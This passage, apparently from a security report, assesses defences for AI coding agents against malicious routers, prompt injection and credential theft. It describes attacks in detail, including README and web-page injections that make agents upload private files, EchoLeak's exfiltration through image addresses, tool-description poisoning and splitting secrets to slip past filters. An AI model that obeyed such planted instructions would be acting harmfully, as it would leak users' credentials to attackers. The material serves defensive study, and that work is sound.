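The researchers then added two defences to Claude Code, which was still set to approve everything automatically. One was a whitelist of approved domains and packages, much like the policy gate, and the other was a review by a separate language model. The reviewer receives a short description of the task, the recent tool calls and the call about to run. Its first stage is strongly biased towards blocking. A second stage reconsiders the calls flagged by the first, and overriding a block requires the user's confirmation. The review requests went directly to the reviewing model's official address, unlike those from the agents' built-in reviews, so the router couldn't alter them.

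The table shows the share of malicious calls each defence stopped. The last column shows how many of the calls each defence blocked were harmless, as a range across the four levels.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Harmless share of blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21.1–25.9% |
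| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 14.9–20.4% |

The whitelist stopped 31% to 44% of the attacks, while the policy gate stopped all of them when the attacker was unaware of it. These results are compatible because the tests used different attacks. Every attack in the gate's main test involved an unapproved download or package, which the gate is designed to detect. The SIDEL attacks were much more varied. Of the 400 malicious calls, 123 write or edit a file instead of running a command, and the gate could miss a subtle bug in such a file because the file may contain no domain or package name.

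Model review did better in most cases because the reviewer could consider what a call would do. But it also left some attacks unchecked, because calls that edit an existing file never triggered a review in these experiments. Such calls made up 49 of the 400 attacks, so even a perfect reviewer would have stopped at most 88%.

For three of the four reviewers, the success rate was more than ten points lower at level 4 than at level 1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 64.4% to 39.8%. A more plausible reply may have made the malicious call harder to recognise, though the design can't establish that. The whitelist's results also varied between levels, even though it follows a fixed rule and ignores the explanation. The study ran each attack only once on each of three bugs, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

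The last column makes the defences look more precise than they would be in ordinary use, because every run contained an attack. At level 1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 745 malicious calls and 74 harmless ones, so only 9% of its blocks were mistakes. If a router attacked only one run in 1,000, the 1,200 runs would contain about one attack. The reviewer would still block at least 74 harmless calls if it behaved the same way, so about 99% of its blocks would be mistakes.

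The reviewer also needs a direct connection to a model provider, and a developer who has one could often use it for the agent itself instead of the router. Review makes the most sense when the direct connection is too expensive for all the agent's traffic but affordable for occasional short checks.

None of these controls prevents passive copying, because the router has the password before it sends a reply.

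| Control | Against tool-call rewriting | Against passive copying |
|---|---|---|
| Short audit of a router | Catches routers that rewrite all the time; misses those whose trigger the test doesn't match | No effect |
| Refusing tool calls when tools are disabled | Catches every such call, but doesn't apply when the agent needs tools | No effect |
| Policy gate with domain and package lists | Blocked 100% of simple attacks at 1.0% false positives, and 0% when the attacker planned for it; a similar whitelist blocked 31–44% of more varied attacks | No effect |
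| Anomaly screening | Flagged 89.0% of plain rewrites and about half of the package swaps and conditional attacks, at 6.7% false positives | No effect; flags honest and copying routers equally often |
| Append-only log | Stops nothing; helps to trace altered commands later | Can't detect copying; shows which secrets the router could have kept |
| Review by a separate model | Blocked 39–64%, with a direct connection to the reviewer | No effect; the reviewer's provider also receives part of the session |

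## Prompt injection and tools that make the agent send the secret

A router can copy the password because the agent sends it the whole conversation anyway. A thief elsewhere on the internet has to make the agent send the password in a separate request, usually by planting instructions in something the agent will read. The user's task did not call for that request, and software on the user's machine can inspect it before it leaves.

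In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent opens, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers deal with SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query before they add the user's text. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data together as ordinary language, with no grammar to separate them.

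Attackers can also work through tool servers, programs that offer an agent tools such as web search or calendar access. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000 tools on one public directory about a year after it opened.

### What a tool server can keep

Suppose an agent sends an error message to a remote tool server for translation, and the message contains the database password. The server has to receive the message to translate it. If the server also saves a copy, the client can't tell, for the same reason that it can't detect a router that copies messages. A check on the outgoing message might have caught the password before it was sent.

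A remote tool server usually receives less information than a router does. Hu and colleagues point out that a tool normally receives only the arguments the agent passes to it, not the user's prompt or the rest of the conversation. A tool installed on the developer's own machine is more dangerous because it runs with the agent's privileges and can open files the agent never mentioned, including the `.env` files where developers often keep keys. But to get secrets to a remote thief, the tool has to send them out, and a firewall on the machine can detect the connection.

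A dishonest tool server can also request more data than it needs. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) briefly describes tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the description but the user doesn't, and the instructions reappear in every later session with that server. If a translation tool's description leads the agent to attach a settings file, a monitor can find the extra file in the tool call.

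### From a hidden instruction to an outgoing request

The best-known case of this kind is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed in 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and place confidential data in the address of an image. The employee's browser would then send out the data by requesting the image, without the employee clicking anything.

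In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a similar attack on a closed test system and recorded the network traffic. The user in their test asked only for a summary of a web page.

| Step | What happens | Where a monitor could act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user gives the agent a web address and asks for a summary | Nothing is wrong yet |
| 2 | The agent's software fetches the page and adds its text and description to the conversation, including an instruction the user can't see | A detector can search the text for instructions, and the software can label it as untrusted |
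| 3 | The model writes a tool call for a web request that contains a key from the conversation | An argument check can look for the key, and a data-flow rule can compare the key's label with the destination |
| 4 | The software executes the call and the request leaves the machine | A firewall can refuse unapproved domains and follow redirects to the real destination |
| 5 | The model returns an ordinary summary | A check on the answer has nothing to find, and the key has already gone |

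EchoLeak differs at steps 3 and 4 because the browser sent the request when it displayed the answer. A check of tool calls alone would miss this, so the program that displays the answer needs its own rule about which outside addresses it may load.

Lan and colleagues ran their attack 480 times, and the agent leaked the secret in about 89% of the runs. Safety checks on the final answer missed 95% of the leaks, catching about 21 of 427. The 89% leak rate is a poor guide to commercial products because the model was small (a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5), its system prompt covered little beyond the format of tool calls, and the researchers had put the secret directly in the conversation. The 95% miss rate depends less on those choices, since an attacker has no reason to disrupt the final answer.

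An attacker can also split a secret across several requests. This cut the researchers' measure of leakage per request by 73% and got past simple data-loss filters, which examine one request at a time. Changes to the agent's prompt gave limited protection. Lists of approved domains and checks on redirects worked considerably better, and because they don't depend on recognising the secret, splitting it doesn't help the attacker.

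### Instructions that look like documentation

Coding agents have a harder version of the problem because their task often requires following instructions in a file. A developer who asks an agent to install a project expects it to do what the project's README says. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 real README files from GitHub, split evenly among five programming languages, and inserted instructions that would send a private file to an outside server. Their main target was a computer-use agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. They counted an attack as successful only if the right file reached the server, which happened in up to 85% of trials.

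The attack worked more often through shell commands than through email. An instruction to copy the file to a server with a shell command worked in 57% to 100% of trials, depending on how many links the agent had to follow to reach the instruction. An instruction to email the same file worked in 14% to 29%. Each figure comes from only seven trials, but the gap is wide. The researchers suggest that models have learned to treat email, but not files and shell commands, as risky.

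They also tried three other agents. One, OpenDevin, found the private file and issued the correct copy command, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. A test that reports only the share of successful thefts would give OpenDevin a perfect score, although its model had done everything the attacker wanted. Han argues for separating cases where the model refused from cases where another layer blocked the attempt. Anyone who gave OpenDevin normal internet access would remove the only safeguard that had stopped the theft.

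People did not notice the planted instructions either. Fifteen participants, mostly with technical backgrounds, each reviewed three READMEs, and none identified an instruction as suspicious. The researchers had asked them to look for unclear sentences, without mentioning security. This task reasonably imitates how people skim a README, but it does not measure how well a developer checking for theft would spot the instructions.

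The same study tested detectors that read a document before the agent does. The language models in the table received a one-line prompt asking whether the README was safe. The other two detectors come from LLM Guard, a set of ready-made filters.

| Detector | Flagged harmless READMEs | Flagged READMEs containing the instruction | Flagged READMEs linking to the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
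| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| LLM Guard, prompt-injection filter | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| LLM Guard, banned-words filter | 70% | 100% | 100% |

LLM Guard's prompt-injection filter flagged the same share of every group, so its flags didn't help tell the groups apart. The banned-words filter flagged everything because its list included words such as "test" and "hello". LLM Guard's secrets filter detected none of the attacks, which makes sense, since an instruction to upload a file doesn't contain a password.

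Kao and colleagues conclude that no detector works reliably without too many false alarms. That seems too harsh on GPT-4o and o3, which flagged nine in ten of the direct instructions and none of the harmless files. But all the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests very small samples. The models did badly when the instruction was in a linked file, probably because the README then contained little that looked suspicious. Running the same check on every file the agent opens might help, but it would add a model call for each one.

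### Checking arguments before a call runs

A monitor can also ignore what the agent has read and inspect what it is about to do. The policy gate described earlier checks commands for unapproved domains and packages. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a more general version that intercepts every tool call before it runs and examines it in three stages:

1. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is more than it can process, it treats the call as suspicious.
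2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for things like database attacks, sensitive file names, and personal data or keys.
3. It applies the user's policies and then allows the call, blocks it, or pauses the agent until a person decides.

The system blocked all 48 attacks in its authors' test and stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. But only 2 of the 48 attacks were attempts to send data out. A check that stops half of all such attempts would catch both a quarter of the time, so the perfect score is very weak evidence that the system prevents theft. The six false alarms all came from ordinary database queries, so the test also doesn't show how often the data-theft rule would interrupt legitimate uploads.

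That rule is a single pattern based on the size of the data and whether it is going to an outside address. Size is a weak clue to theft because a password is only a few characters long. The system also has a pattern for keys, but a model can encode or paraphrase a secret so that it no longer matches. The system checks only calls that pass through the software it has modified. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it misses calls made outside their software, so a malicious tool could avoid the check by opening its own network connection after the agent has called it.

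### Scanning a tool's code

The obvious precaution against a tool that might steal files is to read its code before installing it. Hu and colleagues added one of 13 kinds of malicious behaviour to each of 5,727 real tools, without breaking the tools' advertised functions, and tested six scanners on them. They also scanned 1,147 repositories of unmodified tools to count false alarms.

Their tables for malicious tools give false-negative rates, so a high number means the scanner missed most of the attacks. The figures below are for the two behaviours closest to credential theft.

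| Scanner | Missed tools that send local files out | Missed tools that read stored credentials | Harmless repositories flagged, by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 13% | 5% | 51–82% |
| Semgrep | 60% | 61% | 8–27% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 49% | 67% | 22–47% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 20% | 90% | 0–2% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 36% | 71% | 26–59% |
| All six together | 8% | 4% | 51–82% |

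VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, is nearly useless here. Bandit, a checker for insecure Python code, misses little because it flags most things, including more than half of the harmless repositories. Flagging a tool after an alert from any of the six scanners gives about 753 false alarms in 1,147 repositories, or 66%. Two of the researchers read the code of 200 flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious.

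Cisco's scanner performed better than the study's pessimistic conclusion suggests. It caught 80% of the tools that send files out and flagged only about 7 of the 1,147 harmless repositories. If one tool in 1,000 stole files this way, roughly one in nine of the scanner's flags would be correct, which is a manageable amount of checking for a directory that reviews tools before listing them. The scanner missed 90% of the tools that read stored credentials, but the test for that behaviour required only that a tool read a `.env` file. Many legitimate tools do this to find their own settings, so distinguishing theft from normal use would require information about which keys each tool is entitled to.

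This kind of scanner needs the source code, but many remote tool servers provide only an address to call. Even when the operator publishes code, the user can't check that the server is running it.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it is going, rather than checking a request's contents for patterns. The software labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached as the agent uses the data, and blocks any tool call that would break a rule. The reason for this approach, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), is that a harmless-looking action can be unsafe because of what influenced it.

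A label has two parts. Confidentiality records who may receive the data, and integrity records whether its source is trusted. When two pieces of data *x* and *y* combine, the result carries the stricter value of each:

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

trusted(*x*, *y*) = trusted(*x*) and trusted(*y*)

FIDES, one of the two best-known systems of this kind, keeps such a label for everything its planning model has seen so far. *SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES checks each tool call against that label and the labels of the call's arguments.

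Suppose a developer asks an agent to test the database password and then install the project by following its README. The policy allows an outgoing call only if everything in the conversation is trusted and the destination is allowed to receive all of it.

| Data | Who may receive it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Anyone | Yes |
| The settings file, with the password | The database server | Yes |
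| The README, downloaded from the internet | Anyone | No |

The agent reads the settings file and asks to connect to the database server with the password. The conversation so far contains the request and the settings file, so its label is "database server only, trusted". The software allows the call because the destination is the database server.

Next the agent opens the README, which contains a planted instruction to upload the settings file to an outside server. The conversation's label becomes "database server only, untrusted". If the model follows the instruction, the software denies the upload call, both because the outside server isn't an approved recipient and because untrusted text may have prompted the call. The software doesn't need to recognise the instruction as malicious, so rewording it wouldn't have helped the attacker.

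But the README also contains a legitimate instruction to download a package from PyPI. The label hasn't changed, so the software denies that call too, although it contains no secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how labels can accumulate this way until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. The paper suggests recording how much each output reveals about its sources instead of using all-or-nothing labels, and trusting documentation more if a known maintainer has signed it.

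FIDES partly remedies this. It can hide data in a variable, so that the planning model receives only the variable's name and the data doesn't affect the conversation's label until something reveals it. CaMeL, the other well-known system, separates planning from reading untrusted data. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), in which a privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted data, and a second model reads that data but can't use tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program from the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin and permitted readers of every value, and checks them whenever the program calls a tool. A planted instruction can still corrupt a value that the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program.

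All these systems rely on correct labels at the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that the systems generally trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in text from a malicious page gives it a trusted label. A program can also leak a secret without copying it. If an agent visits one approved page when a password begins with a letter and another when it begins with a digit, anyone who can see which page it visited learns which kind of character comes first. The CaMeL paper demonstrates leaks of this general kind against its own system.

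*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes software for detecting secrets that an agent sends in altered form. The software records which documents the agent has read and classifies the destination of each outgoing message. A second model then compares the message with those documents to look for paraphrases and coded references. The agent can't influence the code that keeps the records, but the second model can still make mistakes in the comparison.

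### What the protection costs

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat accounts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacker's text appears inside realistic emails and files, and that ordinary code then checks for outcomes such as whether money has moved. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's creators reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the kinds of attack it is designed to stop succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens.

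Later tests by other researchers confirm CaMeL's security but find much lower task success. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks written for the study succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which screens incoming text for injected instructions, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. The difference in completed tasks is far too large to attribute to a small sample.

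*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that tamper with the details of a task instead of replacing it. The attacks succeeded between 1.0% and 1.7% of the time, depending on the model and type of attack. CaMeL completed about 13% of the tasks with or without an attack. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, because it has to write a program where another agent would just choose a tool.

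Part of the drop in success may come from the test setup. CaMeL's program has to process a tool's output before the model has seen any, so it needs a description of the output's format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found these descriptions necessary for reasonable results. It argues that they are a modest, one-time addition for each set of tools and notes that the original CaMeL evaluation needed them too.

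Better descriptions won't help when the agent can't know the next step until it has read an untrusted document, as when it installs a project from its README. A system that never lets the README choose an action is safe from the attack on READMEs, but it can't follow the installation instructions without someone's approval.

*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that attack-success rates don't distinguish a model that treats an injected instruction as data from one that ignores the passage altogether. A standard test scores both as a success, but an agent summarising a suspicious email for a security team needs to report what the email says. The study found that models often became safer by suppressing more of the text.

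### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can't measure how well a defence works against an attacker who has studied it. Narisetty and colleagues recount what happened when Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences from an earlier generation, which tried to train the model to resist injected instructions or to detect them in the text. Most of the twelve were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

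Stronger models are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, also recounted by Narisetty and colleagues, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. These figures look a little better than the failure rate climbing towards certainty that Narisetty and colleagues describe. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder to break than others. An attacker who can plant text in 100 places still has a good chance of success. *Language-Based Agent Control* mentions that OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, a newer model.

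Rules enforced outside the model should be harder to beat, because an attacker who persuades the model must still find a harmful action that the rules permit. Direct evidence is thin. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which applies a list of permissions to each tool call, on AgentDojo with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack the researchers wrote with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time.

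They are cautious about that result, which comes from one weak model and one handwritten attack template. An attack of this kind may fail only because the attacker wasn't very good. *AutoDojo* (2026) is somewhat broader, generating new attacks and trying them on five models. Its attacks and AgentDojo's fixed ones each succeeded less than 10% of the time against CaMeL and DRIFT, a system that checks each tool call against a plan.

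The papers that introduced these defences had already raised some of the objections. The CaMeL paper reports leaks in its own system, and the Progent paper includes adaptive attacks on the model that updates Progent's permissions. Independent testing is still patchy. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 claims that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack. Researchers had directly tested 278 of them (42%).

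### The request to the model

The tests above apply to tool calls, but every request to the model also sends data out. In the worked example, the agent read the settings file, and its next request carried the password to the router before the software had checked either tool call.

A stricter policy could list the router as a destination and refuse to send it anything labelled "database server only". The agent could still test the password if the software kept it in a local variable. The model would write a call that names the variable, and the software would fill in the password just before connecting to the database. FIDES's hidden variables and CaMeL's interpreter could both support this, since they already let a model plan with data it hasn't seen. CaMeL's second model would need the same restriction, because it reads tool output directly and may also be accessed through the router.

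## Removing secrets before a request leaves

A secret filter searches the text of each outgoing request for credentials, then removes them or blocks the request. It doesn't need labels, whereas data-flow rules can keep a password away from the router only if something has labelled it as a password.

The filter has to run on the client's side. OpenRouter offers its own filter, which runs before a request reaches the model provider (*Sensitive Info Guardrail*). This can protect a developer from the hops after OpenRouter, but OpenRouter and any reseller between it and the developer will already have received the original text.

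LiteLLM's *Secret Detection/Redaction (Enterprise-only)* describes a similar feature, which turns `API_KEY = 'sk_1234567890abcdef'` into `API_KEY = '[REDACTED]'`. A company that runs LiteLLM on its own network can use it to redact secrets in requests before sending them to an outside router. The LiteLLM machine still receives every secret in plain text, so the flaws described earlier are just as serious there.

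### One request, four things to hide

Suppose an agent's next request contains the following, all invented:

- an AWS key in two parts, the ID `AKIAQ7XN2RVT5KMW3ZPD` and the secret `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`
- a database address with its password, `postgres://app:blue-teapot-17@db.internal/orders`
- a seed phrase, twelve ordinary words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet: `velvet lemon orbit canyon harbor ticket ribbon walnut copper meadow silent anchor`
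- a sentence from an internal design note: "We will close the old billing system in March and move its customers."

### Known key formats

Many providers give their keys a recognisable shape. A long-term AWS key ID starts with `AKIA` and has 16 more characters, so a filter can find it with a regular expression, a pattern that describes which characters may appear where. The secret half of the key has no fixed prefix, so rules for it usually look for a nearby name such as `aws_secret`. A rule for database addresses can find the password between the second colon and the `@`.

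These rules depend on the characters around a key as well as the key itself. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) placed fake keys in different surroundings, such as a quoted setting, a list and a web address. Gitleaks 8.21.2, a widely used scanner, found an AWS key ID in quotation marks but missed the same ID when a comma, a closing bracket or an `&` came straight after it. This happened because its rule allowed only a few characters to follow a key.

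That list contains no backslash. An agent's requests to a model usually travel as JSON, a text format that writes a line break as a backslash and an `n`. A filter that applied this rule to the raw request could therefore miss a key at the end of a line, so it should decode the JSON before searching.

TruffleHog, another common scanner, handled punctuation correctly but did not report an AWS key ID on its own. It found the ID every time when the secret key was also present. This is reasonable, since a thief needs both. In Mishra's scanner, a rule for SendGrid email keys failed whenever a key ended in a hyphen, which should happen to one key in 64.

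Patterns also match things that aren't secrets. Mishra's scanner raised ten alarms in 292,527 lines of real code, and all ten were false. Six came from a documentation template that showed where a username and password should go in a database address.

### Entropy

A filter can also look for strings that appear random. If character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of a string, the string's entropy in bits per character is

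H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

The key ID `AKIAQ7XN2RVT5KMW3ZPD` has 20 characters. Two of them (A and K) appear twice and 16 appear once:

H = 2 × (2/20) × log₂ 10 + 16 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 = 0.664 + 3.458 = 4.12

The ordinary identifier `customer_order_total` is just as long but repeats itself more. Three characters (o, r and t) appear three times, two (e and the underscore) appear twice, and seven appear once:

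H = 3 × (3/20) × log₂(20/3) + 2 × (2/20) × log₂ 10 + 7 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 = 1.232 + 0.664 + 1.513 = 3.41

A threshold of 4 bits separates the two and also catches the secret half of the key, which scores 4.92. It misses the database password, `blue-teapot-17`, which scores 3.38. That is slightly less than the identifier `customer_order_total`, so any threshold low enough to catch the password also flags the identifier. The entropy of *n* characters is at most log₂ *n*, so no password shorter than 16 characters can reach 4 bits.

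*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) includes short secrets with an entropy below 3.5 in its password category. A filter that looks for high entropy can miss these. It also misses a seed phrase if it scores each word separately, because the words are ordinary.

Coding agents read many checksums, encoded images and version IDs, which look random but aren't secrets. One of Mishra's ten false alarms was a constant listing the characters allowed in web addresses. Protect AI's *Secrets Scanner*, part of LLM Guard, uses both known key formats and entropy checks.

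### Exact matching

An organisation already holds many of its secrets in a password manager or vault, so a filter can check each request for those exact values. The filter can store a hash of each secret instead of the secret itself, then hash every run of characters in the request that is the same length as a secret and compare. A request of 100,000 characters contains 99,987 runs of 14 characters, which a laptop can handle. Someone who stole plain hashes of short passwords could recover the passwords by guessing, so the hashes should also depend on a key stored elsewhere.

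This method finds `blue-teapot-17` and the seed phrase as easily as the AWS key, if they are on the list. Long random secrets rarely cause false matches. But if the database password were `orders`, the filter would remove that word from every file the agent read, so the list needs a minimum length for its entries.

Exact matching fails if the secret appears in another form. In Base64, a common way of encoding data as plain text, the password `blue-teapot-17` becomes `Ymx1ZS10ZWFwb3QtMTc=`. This happens even without an attacker, since Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, shows its stored secrets in Base64. Common encodings of each secret can be added to the filter's list, but the filter will still miss a key that the agent reads in two halves from separate tool results, or a seed phrase with a number before each word.

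Nobody seems to have published error rates for exact matching of credentials in agent traffic. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a similar method for personal data. The service already has a record of which customer a request concerns, so it replaces that customer's details without relying on patterns to detect names.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier judges a suspicious string by the text around it, so it can learn that a string after "for example" is probably harmless. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify strings this way in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025). On 1,500 real secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, the model missed 37 secrets and flagged four harmless strings.

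The model classifies only strings that one of 761 regular expressions has already matched, together with 200 characters of context. If none of the expressions matches the seed phrase, it never reaches the model. The data also contained few secrets like the database password. Only about 2% of the 15,084 real secrets were passwords (150) or database or server addresses (162).

The paper counts the model as correct for ignoring a login function containing the password "password", because the value lacked the randomness of a real secret. A filter that applies the same test could let a weak but working password through. The model also sometimes classified the same string differently depending on its context. To address this, a filter can add each string it flags to its exact-match list, so that one detection removes every copy.

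Each verdict took about 0.19 seconds on a powerful graphics card, so checking 100 suspicious strings one at a time would delay a request by about 19 seconds. The filter could reduce this delay by saving its verdicts, since most of the conversation repeats from one request to the next.

The table shows what should happen to the example request under each method.

| Item | Known formats | Entropy above 4 bits | Exact matching | Trained classifier |
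|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS key ID | Removed, unless the next character defeats the rule | Removed | Removed if listed | Probably removed |
| AWS secret | Removed if a telltale name is nearby | Removed | Removed if listed | Probably removed |
| Database password | Removed if there is a rule for database addresses | Crosses | Removed if listed | Uncertain |
| Seed phrase | Crosses without a special rule | Crosses | Removed if listed with the same spacing | Crosses unless a pattern picks it out |
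| Design note | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |

A special rule for seed phrases is practical because most wallets choose the words from a published list of 2,048, and ordinary text is unlikely to contain twelve of those words in a row.

The design note has no such giveaway. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* recommends scrubbing known key formats but warns that this misses sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. Rewording the note wouldn't help much. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) had a small local model rewrite 20 texts that identified a person or organisation only by description, such as a job title and a spouse's employer. A second model judged that all 20 rewrites still revealed who they were about. The description was the content of the request, so removing it would have left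 nothing useful to ask.

### Error rates

Recall is the share of real secrets that a filter finds. Three evaluations report both recall and precision, or the counts needed to calculate them. The largest comparison, *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), tested scanners on GitHub issue reports, which mix prose, logs and code much as an agent's conversation does. Its team overlaps with the one behind the Llama classifier. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 secrets in live web applications.

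| Test material | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reports | 761 patterns alone | 6.8% | 100% |
| Issue reports | Gitleaks | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| Issue reports | TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| Issue reports | IssueGuard's classifier | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| 178 real repositories | IssueGuard's classifier | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| Live web applications | TruffleHog | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| Live web applications | SecretSifter | 86.3% | 77.8% |
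| Source code, half of it real secrets | Fine-tuned Llama | 99.7% | 97.5% |

The 100% recall is an artefact because the researchers used the same 761 patterns to collect the strings, so the data excludes any secret that no pattern matched. This omission also inflates the other recall figures for issue reports and the figure for Llama.

Published figures are not a reliable guide to how well a tool will detect secrets in a particular agent's traffic. TruffleHog found 94% of the secrets in one test and 37% in another, and IssueGuard's precision fell from 92.5% to 51.0% outside its benchmark.

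A filter with good recall can still leak secrets. If it finds each secret 92.9% of the time and its misses are independent, it has a 48% chance of removing every secret from a session that contains ten. Manual checking doesn't look like a promising alternative. In IssueGuard's trial with 50 participants, 66% overlooked secrets when checking issue reports by hand, although they knew they were supposed to look for them.

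Agyemang and colleagues generated 1,300 synthetic requests to a model and filtered them. They counted a sensitive item as leaked if the item, or any piece of it at least four characters long, remained. With pattern matching alone, 52.1% of the sensitive items in secret-heavy configuration files leaked. Adding software that recognises names of people and organisations reduced this to 31.8%. For proprietary code, the figures were 90.5% and 58.5%.

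The four-character rule makes those rates overstate the risk, since an attacker can do little with a fragment of a password. The combined filter leaked the complete item in 16.2% of cases for configuration files and 42.8% for code. The patterns caught every AWS access key but missed passwords and internal machine names. Some gaps are easy to close. Adding a single pattern for employee numbers cut their leak rate from 79.8% to zero, and a company could do the same for its own key formats.

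### Placeholders

Deleting a password often stops the agent from doing its job. Placeholder substitution avoids this in much the same way as the local variable described earlier, except that the filter picks out what to hide:

1. The agent reads the settings file. The filter replaces the password with `[DB_PASSWORD_1]` and remembers which value it stands for.
2. The router and the model receive `postgres://app:[DB_PASSWORD_1]@db.internal/orders`.
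3. The model returns a tool call that tests the connection with that address.
4. Software on the developer's machine puts the real password back and runs the tool.
5. The filter checks the tool's output before the agent sends it to the model, in case the tool printed the password.

Substitution also makes false alarms less disruptive. If the filter replaces a harmless checksum, the model can usually work with the placeholder and the software restores the checksum locally, whereas a blocking filter would stop the agent. It therefore makes sense to set a substituting filter to flag more strings than a blocking one. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) instead describes a design that releases low-confidence items unprotected unless they belong to a high-risk category. That category should include credentials.

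Agyemang and colleagues' software restores placeholders as soon as the reply arrives, whatever the reply contains. This is risky because a router that rewrites tool calls could put `[DB_PASSWORD_1]` into a command that contacts a server the router controls, and the client would fill in the password. Software should restore each value only for the tool and destination that need it, so that this password can go only to `db.internal`.

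The method breaks down in several other situations:

- **A tool returns a new secret.** If the agent creates an access key and the command prints it, the key isn't on any list yet, and the filter has to recognise it from its format. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Console logs, debugging output and similar exposures made up 73.5% of the 1,371 credential problems it attributes to careless development.
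- **The model has to work on the value.** If the connection fails because the password contains an `@`, which has a special meaning in a database address, the model can't discover this from a placeholder. *Prϵϵmpt* (2025) gives the example of asking for all bank accounts with more than $2,000 after a filter has hidden the balances.
- **The model changes the placeholder.** It might shorten the name, leave it out or invent another. *PromptGraph* (2026) leaves such placeholders unresolved instead of guessing, which is safe but can leave the agent with a broken command or settings file.

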